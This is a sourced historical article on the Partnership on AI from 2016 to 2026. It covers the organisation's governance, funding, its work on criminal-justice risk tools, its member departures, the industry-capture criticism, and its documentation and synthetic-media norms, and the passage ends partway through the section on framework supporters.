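# The Partnership on AI, 2016–2026

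## Founding, membership, money and control

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that publishes recommended practices for building and using artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. It now has more than 140 member organisations, which it calls Partners, including universities, civil liberties groups, news organisations and most of the large American AI developers.

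PAI is a multistakeholder body, one in which companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments work out rules or advice together. It mainly publishes voluntary norms, which are practices it asks organisations to follow, with no legal penalty for those that do not. Companies provide about half of its money and fill about half of its board, which is why critics have accused it of industry capture. Industry capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it deals with, through its wording, its choice of subjects or the credibility it gives them.

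### The 2016 announcement

The idea came from research scientists at competing companies. They had been talking for about a year and began to discuss a joint nonprofit early in 2016, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). On 28 September they announced it at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. Each company had a senior researcher behind the project: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, for Google. Horvitz and Suleyman became interim co-chairs.

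The founders wanted to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. The subjects they listed included fairness, transparency, privacy, the reliability of the technology and the way people work with it. They promised to publish their research under an open licence and share details of their meetings. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported their statement that the new body "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". eWeek's account of this promise included the qualifier "for the moment at least". PAI has kept to that description since, but it does advise governments. Its older *Frequently Asked Questions* called it a resource to policymakers, and in 2025 it helped draft a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

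Parloff thought the partnership was aimed at least partly at defusing public fear of AI. Horvitz gave a different reason in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, saying that competition rewarded whichever company had slightly better algorithms and that research on the social consequences had fallen behind. Both explanations can be true, and the companies could act on either motive without giving up control over their products.

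Five companies announced PAI, and six have the status of founders, though counts range from five to seven. PAI's timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists five. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) also names DeepMind, for a total of six, but Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and the two have always shared one board seat. Apple joined in January 2017, but PAI called it a founding member because the company had worked with the group since before the launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Joins Partnership on AI* (2017).

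### From an industry group to a mixed board

The original plan was a board of ten, half from the companies and half from outside. Apple's arrival raised the number to twelve. In January 2017 PAI appointed Apple's Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company that created Siri, and six directors from outside the founding companies. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) listed Dario Amodei among the six. He was then a researcher at OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory at the time. PAI says it became a multistakeholder organisation with these appointments. Until then it had been a project of technology companies that planned to invite others.

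The Partnership had no permanent head until October 2017, when it appointed Terah Lyons as its first executive director. Lyons had worked on technology policy in the Obama White House. The staff then grew quickly, with 21 people joining in 2019. Rebecca Finlay, then a director, later succeeded Lyons and is now chief executive.

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The tax returns collected by the newsroom ProPublica, in *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, show six directors from each side in 2017. The 2018 return lists directors from all six founding companies but only three from elsewhere: the economist Jason Furman, the civil liberties lawyer Carol Rose and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation. In both years the treasurer, Verity Harding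 of DeepMind, and the secretary, Frank Torres of Microsoft, also came from founding companies. Vacancies may explain the 2018 imbalance, but the companies still seem to have had a board majority for at least part of PAI's early life.

### Who governs PAI now

In 2024 Partnership on AI enlarged its board, adding directors from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Brown University, Capital One, the Ford Foundation, Microsoft and the University of Pretoria. In August 2025 it announced three replacements: Helen King replaced Ben Coppin for Google DeepMind, Roslyn Docktor replaced Rossi for IBM, and Christina Colclough, a specialist in workers' rights, replaced the law professor William Covington. Applying those changes to the earlier roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team* gives eighteen directors, nine from each side.

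| Type of employer | Directors' employers after August 2025 | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft | 6 |
| Other companies | Capital One, Intel, OpenAI | 3 |
| Civil society and research institutes | ACLU, Brookings Institution, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, The Why Not Lab | 4 |
| Universities | Brown University, University of Pretoria | 2 |
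| Philanthropy | Ford Foundation, AI Collaborative | 2 |
| Media | BBC | 1 |

The board is balanced between companies and not-for-profits only if the BBC counts as a not-for-profit and OpenAI as a company. This is a change from 2017, when OpenAI's Amodei was one of the non-company directors.

The chair worked for a founding company for more than eight years. Horvitz held the post until October 2023, when Partnership on AI (2023) named Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, as his successor. Holland was still chair in December 2025. On 25 March 2026 Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC, as chair. The new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, so nobody from a founding company now holds any of the three posts.

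It is less clear how many founding companies still have a seat. All six had one in the roster above. Holland has since become chair emeritus, and PAI named no successor from Apple in the March announcement. Meta's Joelle Pineau is no longer a vice-chair, and it is unclear whether Meta kept an ordinary seat. There is a smaller doubt about IBM, because Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists King and Colclough as the year's new directors but omits Docktor. The evidence is strongest for Google DeepMind, whose director joined in 2025, and Microsoft, whose director joined in 2024.

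The Partnership on AI's directors oversee its finances, approve its overall research and strategic framework, and vote on every application to become a Partner. Under the organization's rules, they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This protects the wording of reports from the board, but gives less protection to the choice of subjects, because the framework the board approves shapes what the staff work on.

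### The Partners

PAI had just over 100 Partners in 13 countries at the end of 2019 and more than 120 in 2024. It added 13 in 2025, and that year's annual report lists 141 names, with Google, Google.org and DeepMind listed separately. In April 2026 it added five more, which would bring the total to 146 if none had left: the law firm DLA Piper, the research institute ELLIS Alicante, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and the Windfall Trust.

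The leading AI developers that belong to PAI are OpenAI, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, and Elon Musk's xAI are not members. Baidu left in 2020, and no large Chinese developer now belongs. PAI's norms therefore reach most, but not all, leading American developers through membership.

Only about 25 of the 141 listed Partners are companies, but companies hold half of the board seats and provide about half of PAI's income. The long list of universities and charities is therefore good evidence of who takes part in PAI's discussions, but it doesn't reliably show who has leverage over the organisation.

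### Money

In 2016, the founding companies pledged several years of funding but did not disclose the amount. PAI's tax returns (Form 990) give its totals from 2017 onwards.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
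| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

PAI built up a reserve of almost $14 million in its first two years, when it had few staff and the founders' multi-year grants were its main support. It then ran a deficit in each of the next five years and used up a little over half of the reserve. A jump in contributions ended the deficits in 2024. PAI had 28 employees that year, and their salaries made up nearly two-thirds of its spending.

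Companies contributed 53 per cent of Partnership on AI's revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to its 2025 annual report. The Ford, Knight, Sloan and MacArthur foundations have all supported it. In 2020 the MacArthur Foundation awarded it $800,000 over two and a half years, and in May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund. Some of these donors have other ties to PAI. The Ford Foundation, for example, is also a Partner and employs one of PAI's directors.

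American tax law provides another measure of PAI's dependence on large donors. To qualify as a public charity, an organisation like PAI normally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public. It must exclude from that share whatever any one private donor gave above 2 per cent of total support over five years. For PAI in 2020–2024, the threshold was about $701,000. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports $14,988,559 in gifts above the threshold, or 45 per cent of the $33,346,641 it received in contributions over the five years. PAI still passed the test easily, with public support of 52.39 per cent. The large donors could be companies or private foundations, and the calculation does not separate the two.

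PAI protects itself against its funders mainly by restricting the conditions attached to their money. PAI's *Our Funding* distinguishes general support, money for specific projects with agreed outputs, and contributions from corporate Partners. The corporate contributions count as general operating support. In law they are gifts that the company has not earmarked and for which it receives no goods or services. Each for-profit Partner contributes every year; PAI's older FAQ called these payments membership dues.

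The fuller statement of the rule covers only "primary corporate funding", and companies have also paid for specific programs. DeepMind funded a research fellowship on diversity and inclusion, as Lyons reported in Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020). Partnership on AI's *Announcements* lists a fund that PAI and Microsoft launched in December 2024 to support a new group of AI experts. These cases show that companies sometimes give money for a set purpose, but not that any company bought a conclusion. The rule also leaves the most obvious form of pressure in place, since a company unhappy with PAI's work can stop giving.

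### How PAI makes a norm

PAI first chooses a subject within the framework its board has approved, giving priority to timely projects that could have a large effect and to which its Partners have something particular to contribute. It then gathers people from Partner organisations in a working group or steering committee. The first working groups, in 2018, dealt with fairness and transparency, safety-critical AI, labour and the economy, and AI's social influence. The first steering committee, on AI and the media, followed in 2019.

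These groups identify the problem and advise on what guidance should cover. PAI's staff write the draft, partners comment on it, and for major guidance PAI also invites public comment. The staff then revise the draft and publish it under PAI's name. Details vary by project. Since October 2025, PAI has also had a standing council of outside researchers, the SAIGE Council, to advise on the independence and rigour of its work.

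No Partner has a veto. PAI states, in both Lyons's 2020 letter and its current governance rules, that Partners contribute collectively but "never individually dictate" the result. This rules out control by one company, but it does not address several companies with the same interest pressing for the same change. Staff who want those companies to adopt the guidance have a reason to listen to them.

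Publication creates no obligation for anyone. A company can help to shape a draft, decline to follow the finished norm and remain a Partner.

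## First positions, departures and the charge of industry capture, 2018–2021

One of PAI's first attempts to influence public policy concerned bail in California. In 2018 the state enacted Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), a law to abolish cash bail and use risk assessment tools to help decide who should wait for trial in jail. These tools are statistical models that estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. They usually combine personal details, criminal history and questionnaire answers into a score, and most are much simpler than modern AI systems. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, every county would have had to use one to classify each arrested person as low, medium or high risk. Judges would still have made the final decision (KQED, *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, 2020).

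### The dispute over PAI's draft

In *Criminal Procedure* (2018), the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, proposed two rules on the use of the scores and invited comments by 14 December. In November PAI's staff began preparing a collective statement to the council and asked academic Partners to contribute, telling them there was "room to impact this legislation". Commenting on draft rules is a mild form of influence, but the message shows that the staff hoped to affect how the law worked, two years after the founders had said they did not intend to lobby.

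Four researchers at the MIT Media Lab, a Partner, objected to the draft in December. One, the graduate student Rodrigo Ochigame, described the dispute a year later in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The researchers opposed risk assessment tools outright. The models learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which reflect the actions of police and courts and are a poor guide to what people did. But PAI's draft set minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. One researcher complained in an email that this would "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

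The group urged Joichi Ito, the Lab's director, to publicly leave PAI and form a rival alliance. Ito shared some of their concerns. The financier David Siegel had just proposed a self-regulatory body for search and social media companies, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities firms. Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups, and said of PAI that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as bail risk scores. The Lab still stayed a member. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body for AI that would, like Siegel's, be modelled on FINRA, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

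Ochigame also described a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to requests for comment. Ochigame was not a neutral observer, having volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that opposed the tools, and left Ito's research group in August 2019 over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But the article quotes emails from the time, which are good evidence that some Partners thought the draft too weak. Who weakened it is less clear from them, because none of the quoted messages names a company that asked for a change.

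### The 2019 report on risk assessment

PAI's work on SB 10 grew into a study of risk assessment tools across the United States. In April 2019 it published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which set ten minimum requirements. Some 30 to 40 Partners contributed suggestions or text.

| | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict | Records show arrests, not crimes, and police arrest some groups more often for similar conduct |
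| 2 | Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model | Leaving out race is not enough, because other variables can stand in for it |
| 3 | Tools must not merge different predictions | Missing a court date and committing a crime have different causes and need different responses |
| 4 | Users must be able to interpret predictions easily | Judges may misunderstand what a risk category means |
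| 5 | Tools must show how uncertain their predictions are | An estimate of 60 per cent could hide a range of 55–65 or 30–90 |
| 6 | Users must have training | Judges and lawyers need to know the error rates and how to challenge a score |
| 7 | Policymakers must make the policy choices | The threshold for "high risk" affects how many people courts detain |
| 8 | Designs and training data must be open to review | Trade secrecy prevents independent checks |
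| 9 | Tools must keep records that make scores reproducible | Defendants need them to contest mistakes |
| 10 | Jurisdictions must evaluate and audit the tools in use | Crime, policing and court practice vary from place to place |

The fourth requirement drew on a study of one tool with five risk levels. Only 35 per cent of defendants at the top level missed their trial or were rearrested before it, although a judge might reasonably assume that this level meant a risk of more than 80 per cent.

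The second requirement is harder to meet because different definitions of fairness conflict. One definition, calibration within groups, requires a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. Another requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to get a high score whatever their race. Suppose a tool is calibrated so that 60 per cent of people labelled high risk are rearrested, and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk. If it labels 50 people in a group of 100 as high risk, 60 people will not be rearrested, 20 of whom were labelled high risk. If it labels only 10 people in another group of 100 as high risk, 76 will not be rearrested, 4 of whom were labelled high risk. The false positive rates are 33 per cent and 5 per cent, even though each label means the same risk in both groups. PAI concluded that developers generally cannot satisfy both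 definitions with criminal justice data, so somebody has to decide which errors matter more.

An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain people without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify such detention. PAI did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points, though it thought using the tools to release more people automatically might be reasonable. Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the accompanying press release, advised policymakers either to avoid using the tools in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to resolve the ten problems.

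PAI presented these as widely held views among AI researchers, but cautioned against reading the report as the view of any specific member.

By then the advice had little chance of changing SB 10. The bail industry had financed a referendum, Proposition 25, and the law was on hold until the vote. In November 2020 Californians rejected the law by 56.4 to 43.6 per cent, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020), which kept cash bail in place. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* noted that many counties already used risk assessment tools, and the vote did not ban them.

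PAI's staff took a firmer position in April 2020 against one use of PATTERN, a federal tool that estimates the risk that a prisoner will be rearrested. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to consider PATTERN scores when choosing prisoners to move to home confinement. Those who scored above the minimum risk level would not get priority. Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020), in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, objected that the tool had not been designed or tested for this purpose. It counted rearrests for mostly minor offences as a danger to the public and took no account of illnesses such as diabetes that made COVID-19 more dangerous.

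The effect was also likely to differ by race. An earlier version of PATTERN gave the minimum score to 7 per cent of African American men and 30 per cent of White men, according to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*. The staff accepted that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose, planning programmes to reduce reoffending, and repeated that they did not speak for any member. Almost four weeks earlier, Upturn (2020), a group that works on technology and justice, had published a letter to Barr opposing the same use of PATTERN.

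### Baidu joins and leaves

The Chinese search company Baidu joined PAI in October 2018. PAI called it the first member from China, although WARC pointed out that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology already belonged. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was incomplete. PAI planned to recruit more Chinese companies and civil society groups.

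Baidu left in June 2020. It blamed high membership fees and its own finances, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which drew on a report in Wired. Wired estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Clark, in *Import AI 202*, a newsletter on AI research and policy, found the financial explanation puzzling for the same reason.

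The more common explanation was the worsening relationship between the United States and China. IndiaAI recounted that the US government had put several Chinese AI companies on a list that stopped them from working with American firms without permission, and had restricted Huawei's access to advanced chips. This makes a political motive plausible, but the case for it rests on the timing and the size of the fee. PAI lost its only large Chinese company less than two years after presenting the company's arrival as a step towards a global partnership.

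### Access Now and facial recognition

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a Partner. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had joined hoping to influence companies, but had not found that PAI changed their attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. The complaint was about influence more than numbers, since more than half of PAI's members at the time were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

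The letter also described a disagreement over method. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on some uses of AI, particularly a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition earlier in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Access Now concluded that it could not reconcile PAI's work with its own views.

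Partners were on both sides of that dispute. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, according to VentureBeat (2020). Amazon and Microsoft had announced temporary halts to police sales in June 2020, during large protests over racial justice. The halts showed that the companies could change course under pressure, but they are not evidence that PAI had persuaded them.

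Lyons replied to the resignation in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that PAI worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour and hoped to see results over the following year. Building agreement among such different organisations was slow, and PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said it had laid the groundwork and was starting to see "incremental choices" that companies had made because of their involvement.

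She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. She also said that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies or organisations involved. The first example shows that two companies took part in a project, but not that either changed a product or policy. The second would be better evidence of influence, but outsiders could not check it without names.

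On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always in the best position to take a stance. She said it could still help inform the debate and get its Partners talking directly to each other. She also acknowledged that PAI had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies. The week before, a congressional subcommittee had accused Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google of holding monopoly power. PAI did have a new project on a related problem, how to share the economic gains from AI more widely.

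### The change of leadership

Two months later PAI announced that Lyons would leave on 31 January 2021. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020), she gave a new opportunity and personal commitments as her reasons. The statement did not connect her departure with Access Now's resignation. Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research who had been on PAI's board since early 2020, took over as acting executive director in February. She became chief executive in October 2021 after an international search.

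The Partnership on AI reported just over 100 member organisations at the end of 2019 and "nearly 100" when it announced the appointment. Unless PAI had changed how it counted, slightly more members had left than joined in between.

### Testing the charge of industry capture

The critics claimed that PAI diluted its wording, avoided subjects awkward for its founders, and lent the companies credibility they had not earned.

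The published advice was worded more strongly than Ochigame suggested. Ochigame quoted a line from the final statement saying that many experts thought a risk score alone could never justify detention, and called it a "meek concession". Almost the same line appears in PAI's press release of April 2019, immediately after the advice to avoid the tools or resolve their problems. Ochigame's article did not mention that advice. The report also advised legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms whenever they could, not just with cash bail. This went some way beyond treating bias as a problem of bad data.

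Some Partners still wanted PAI to go further. Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed SB 10 and argued that the proposed court rules contained no meaningful safeguards against abuse of the tools. PAI left open the possibility of improving the tools. Within days of the report's publication, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had promoted pretrial risk assessment, backed it in *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). An analyst at Upturn also praised the report, saying that no American jurisdiction he knew of was close to meeting its requirements. The report was a compromise that both supporters and critics of the tools could endorse, but dozens of organisations could have reached it without any pressure from the founding companies.

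The choice of subjects is a more serious problem for PAI. Ochigame observed that none of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools for bail, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger facial recognition market. PAI criticised the bail tools and, a year later, took no position on facial recognition. Its opposition to PATTERN, a government tool, is consistent with this.

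Disagreement among PAI's members could also explain the difference. Its experts largely agreed about the bail tools, while its Partners were openly divided over facial recognition, and an organisation that works by consensus will tend to stay silent when its members disagree. But the companies that sold facial recognition were part of that disagreement, and they benefited from it without needing a veto, because silence from PAI was better for them than a call for a ban. PAI did do some work that applied to systems its founders built, including ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine-learning systems that began in 2019. However, documenting a product is a much smaller demand on a company than withdrawing it, so the project does not answer Ochigame's point. The record is consistent with PAI taking its strongest positions where its founders had the least at stake, though two or three cases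 cannot prove a motive.

The evidence on borrowed credibility is mostly indirect. The Media Lab researchers feared that the names of MIT and the ACLU made an industry project look independent. They claimed in one email that nonprofits had no power at all, which was too strong, since PAI had set up its board to be split equally between companies and not-for-profit organisations. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on the funding of AI ethics. They argued in their introduction that the field depended financially on the companies it was trying to hold to account. This places PAI within a wider problem but adds no evidence about PAI itself.

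The press sometimes gave the companies credit for PAI's work despite its disclaimers. InsideSources introduced the 2019 report by saying that "Big Tech" thought using algorithms in pretrial detention was a bad idea, and named Amazon, Facebook and Google as members. The companies did not have to endorse the report to be named in the story. Civil society members continued to publish their own positions and could resign, as Access Now did. But PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whether a company had supported a recommendation, opposed it or taken no part.

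## Norms for documenting AI systems and labelling AI-generated media, 2019–2025

PAI launched ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles) in the spring of 2019. PAI wanted developers to write down what a machine-learning system is for, how they built it and how well it works, so that customers, auditors and the people it affects would have something to check. Many organisations were already promising transparency. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) cited a collection of 50 sets of AI principles, 47 of which mentioned it. But teams interpreted the word differently, and the principles gave engineers little idea of what to do.

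### What developers should record

Researchers had already designed several templates. A datasheet describes a dataset and can run to ten pages or more. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, limitations and test results, and may fit on one page. Raji and Yang linked datasheets to Microsoft, model cards to Google and a third template to IBM. Raji had helped design model cards. Some templates covered only data, others only language systems, and there was no agreement on which information was essential.

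Raji and Yang wanted to combine these efforts into guidelines for the whole life of a system. Partnership on AI published its *ABOUT ML Reference Document* in 2021, with separate suggestions for datasets and models. The table lists the project's main recommendations for what developers should record.

| Stage | What to record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system's objectives and intended uses | The team can check later whether it has kept to them |
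| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and the risks of collecting, using and releasing them | Developers have to consider problems such as privacy early on |
| Model | Design decisions and measured performance | Users and auditors can judge where the model is suitable |
| Deployment | Maintenance requirements | The system and its records stay up to date |

Raji and Yang thought writing the document was as valuable as the document itself, because it made teams consider ethical problems at every step. They planned recommendations that teams could adapt, rather than a rigid list of requirements. Such guidance is easier to adopt, but it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company has followed it.

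PAI borrowed parts of its process from the bodies that write internet standards. The project's steering committee, 30 people from Partner organisations, approved drafts by "rough consensus". Raji and Yang noted that civil rights groups, governments and people affected by AI had had little say in the earlier templates. PAI therefore arranged for the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab to run panels with people whom technology policy usually overlooks.

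The expertise still came largely from the designers of the existing templates. All six outside experts who advised PAI on its first trial of the guidance had co-written one of those templates. They were well qualified, but their involvement also suggests that ABOUT ML asked the founding companies to do something their own researchers were already proposing.

### Three trials of the guidance

PAI tried the guidance with three organisations in 2022 and 2023. The first was Biologit, an Irish start-up whose product collects drug safety information from medical journals. Its staff had already written extensive documentation using ABOUT ML and other guides but still had questions about what to document, why and for whom, according to PAI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*. They wrote many documents ad hoc or long after a release, so some risked going out of date. Bruno Ohana, Biologit's chief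 technology officer, later said the documents had become more targeted and relevant.

The second trial was with the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (UN OCHA). Its data centre runs a voluntary review of models that predict humanitarian crises. Aid organisations submit a model card, and volunteer experts check the model for technical and ethical problems. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) described several weaknesses in this process. Model cards were tedious to complete, and organisations might leave out information that reflected badly on them. Organisations did not have to make the changes that reviewers recommended, and reviewers often could not see whether their work had any effect.

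The UN OCHA team found the workshops useful for rethinking its goals but had not yet acted on what it learned. One participant wanted more "tangible action" to change the review process.

Intuit, an American financial software company with more than 10,000 employees, took part in the third trial. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (Tanjaya, 2024) reported that four employees attended five workshops in the spring and summer of 2023. They studied a model used on identification fields in tax documents. Records about the model were spread across five kinds of software, including Slack, GitHub and Google Docs, and other teams at the company kept theirs differently. By the end, the participants had outlined an ideal model card. Intuit also wanted help with documentation for legal compliance, but the trial did not cover this.

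*Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) compared the documentation projects at Biologit, UN OCHA and Intuit. Participants in all three often said that maintaining and updating documents was a problem. They rated the time required as high and the financial cost as low. Biologit and UN OCHA also struggled to decide who their readers were and to explain technical information to them. Intuit's staff had trouble getting information from the teams that owned the data and models.

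These trials were small, and PAI wrote the summaries itself. The trials are good evidence of why documentation is difficult even for willing organisations, but they don't show that it made any system safer or fairer. None of the three organisations was a founder of PAI.

### Who used the work

PAI says that two US government bodies cited ABOUT ML. The White House did so in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. The Blueprint's *Notice and Explanation* section describes a framework by "a collection of non-profit organizations and companies" and names PAI in an endnote. The framework is one of several examples, including model cards, which appear in the next endnote. Tanjaya described the citation as recognition of an important effort to put principles into practice, which is a generous reading of one sentence and an endnote.

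The Partnership on AI (PAI) timeline says that the "National Security Council" cited ABOUT ML in recommendations to Congress in 2020. The body was actually the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory commission that Congress had created in 2018. The preface to NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also misnames the commission, which may explain the mistake. NSCAI advised national security agencies to document data origins, algorithms, intended uses, test results and maintenance needs. This list is very close to ABOUT ML's, so a citation is plausible. However, it would not be strong evidence of outside recognition, because Eric Horvitz was a member of the commission while he chaired PAI's board.

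Standards bodies have since taken up AI documentation. The *Extended Outline* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a standard with templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST had considered covering whole AI systems but proposed leaving them out, so its draft is narrower than ABOUT ML.

PAI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020 to collect reports of AI harms and malfunctions, and it now holds more than 1,000. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over. In 2021 PAI published advice on the fair treatment of data enrichment workers, who label data and check the output of models. PAI says that Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022. This claim of influence names both the company and the guidance, which makes it more specific than the one Terah Lyons offered in 2020, when Access Now complained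 that PAI had not changed companies' attitudes.

### From detecting deepfakes to disclosing them

PAI's work on synthetic media began with detection. In 2019 Facebook organised the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises manipulated video, and PAI oversaw its governance with help from the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. The experience made some participants doubtful about detection, and one person from a media organisation later concluded that using the detectors would be unethical because deepfake makers can learn to evade them.

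People who make or share synthetic media can instead disclose it. PAI and the nonprofit First Draft published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media in 2020. In February 2023 PAI released broader recommendations, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, usually called the Synthetic Media Framework. More than 100 people and organisations had given feedback. Ten organisations supported it at launch: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS.

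The framework covers realistic images, audio and video, but not text. Its three main ideas are consent from the people depicted, disclosure that content is synthetic, and transparency about what the tools can do and how people may use them. PAI distinguishes two forms of disclosure:

- Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label, a caption, a spoken notice or a visible watermark.
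- Indirect disclosure is a signal within the file that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark.

The duties depend on what an organisation does, and one organisation can have several roles.

| Role | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Software companies, open-source developers, academic researchers | Explain the tools' limits and risks; make best efforts to add indirect disclosure; publish a policy on acceptable use and seek to enforce it |
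| Creators | Studios, artists, influencers, activists | Explain how they obtained consent; disclose synthetic elements, especially where these change how people understand the content |
| Publishers | Broadcasters, newspapers | Label synthetic content clearly; make sure that both its creator and its subjects agreed to publication; correct mistakes promptly |
| Platforms | Social media companies | Look for harmful synthetic media; label, demote or remove it; explain the rules to users |

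Publishers and platforms should also disclose that other people's content is synthetic when they can detect this with confidence. Creators do not have to explain how they obtained consent for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses.

An image made with Adobe's Firefly shows how the duties fit together. Adobe, the builder, attaches an invisible watermark and signed metadata to record that AI generated the image. The creator posts it on a social network with a caption saying it is synthetic. The platform's software reads the metadata and displays a label, even if the creator forgets the caption. If the builder adds no signal, or somebody removes it, the platform must rely on the creator's honesty or on unreliable detection software. PAI acknowledged in the framework that nobody had found a fully durable form of disclosure.

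The signed metadata in this example follows a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to PAI's timeline, its members envisioned C2PA at a PAI meeting in 2019, and their conversations inspired it. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) traces C2PA to an initiative led by Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times in 2020 and doesn't mention the meeting, although Claire Leibowicz ran PAI's work on synthetic media and was well placed to know about it. The two accounts are compatible, since Adobe, Microsoft and The New York Times all took part in PAI's synthetic media work, and people from competing companies could easily have discussed the idea at a PAI event. But the evidence that the meeting led to C2PA comes only from PAI, and it was the companies that later built the standard.

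### What supporters reported

PAI does not audit or certify supporters. Its website compares the framework to a constitution, "not a set of laws", and many of the framework's duties require only "best efforts" or "reasonable" measures. Supporters did agree to join PAI's discussions and to contribute a case study every year on how they had applied the framework.

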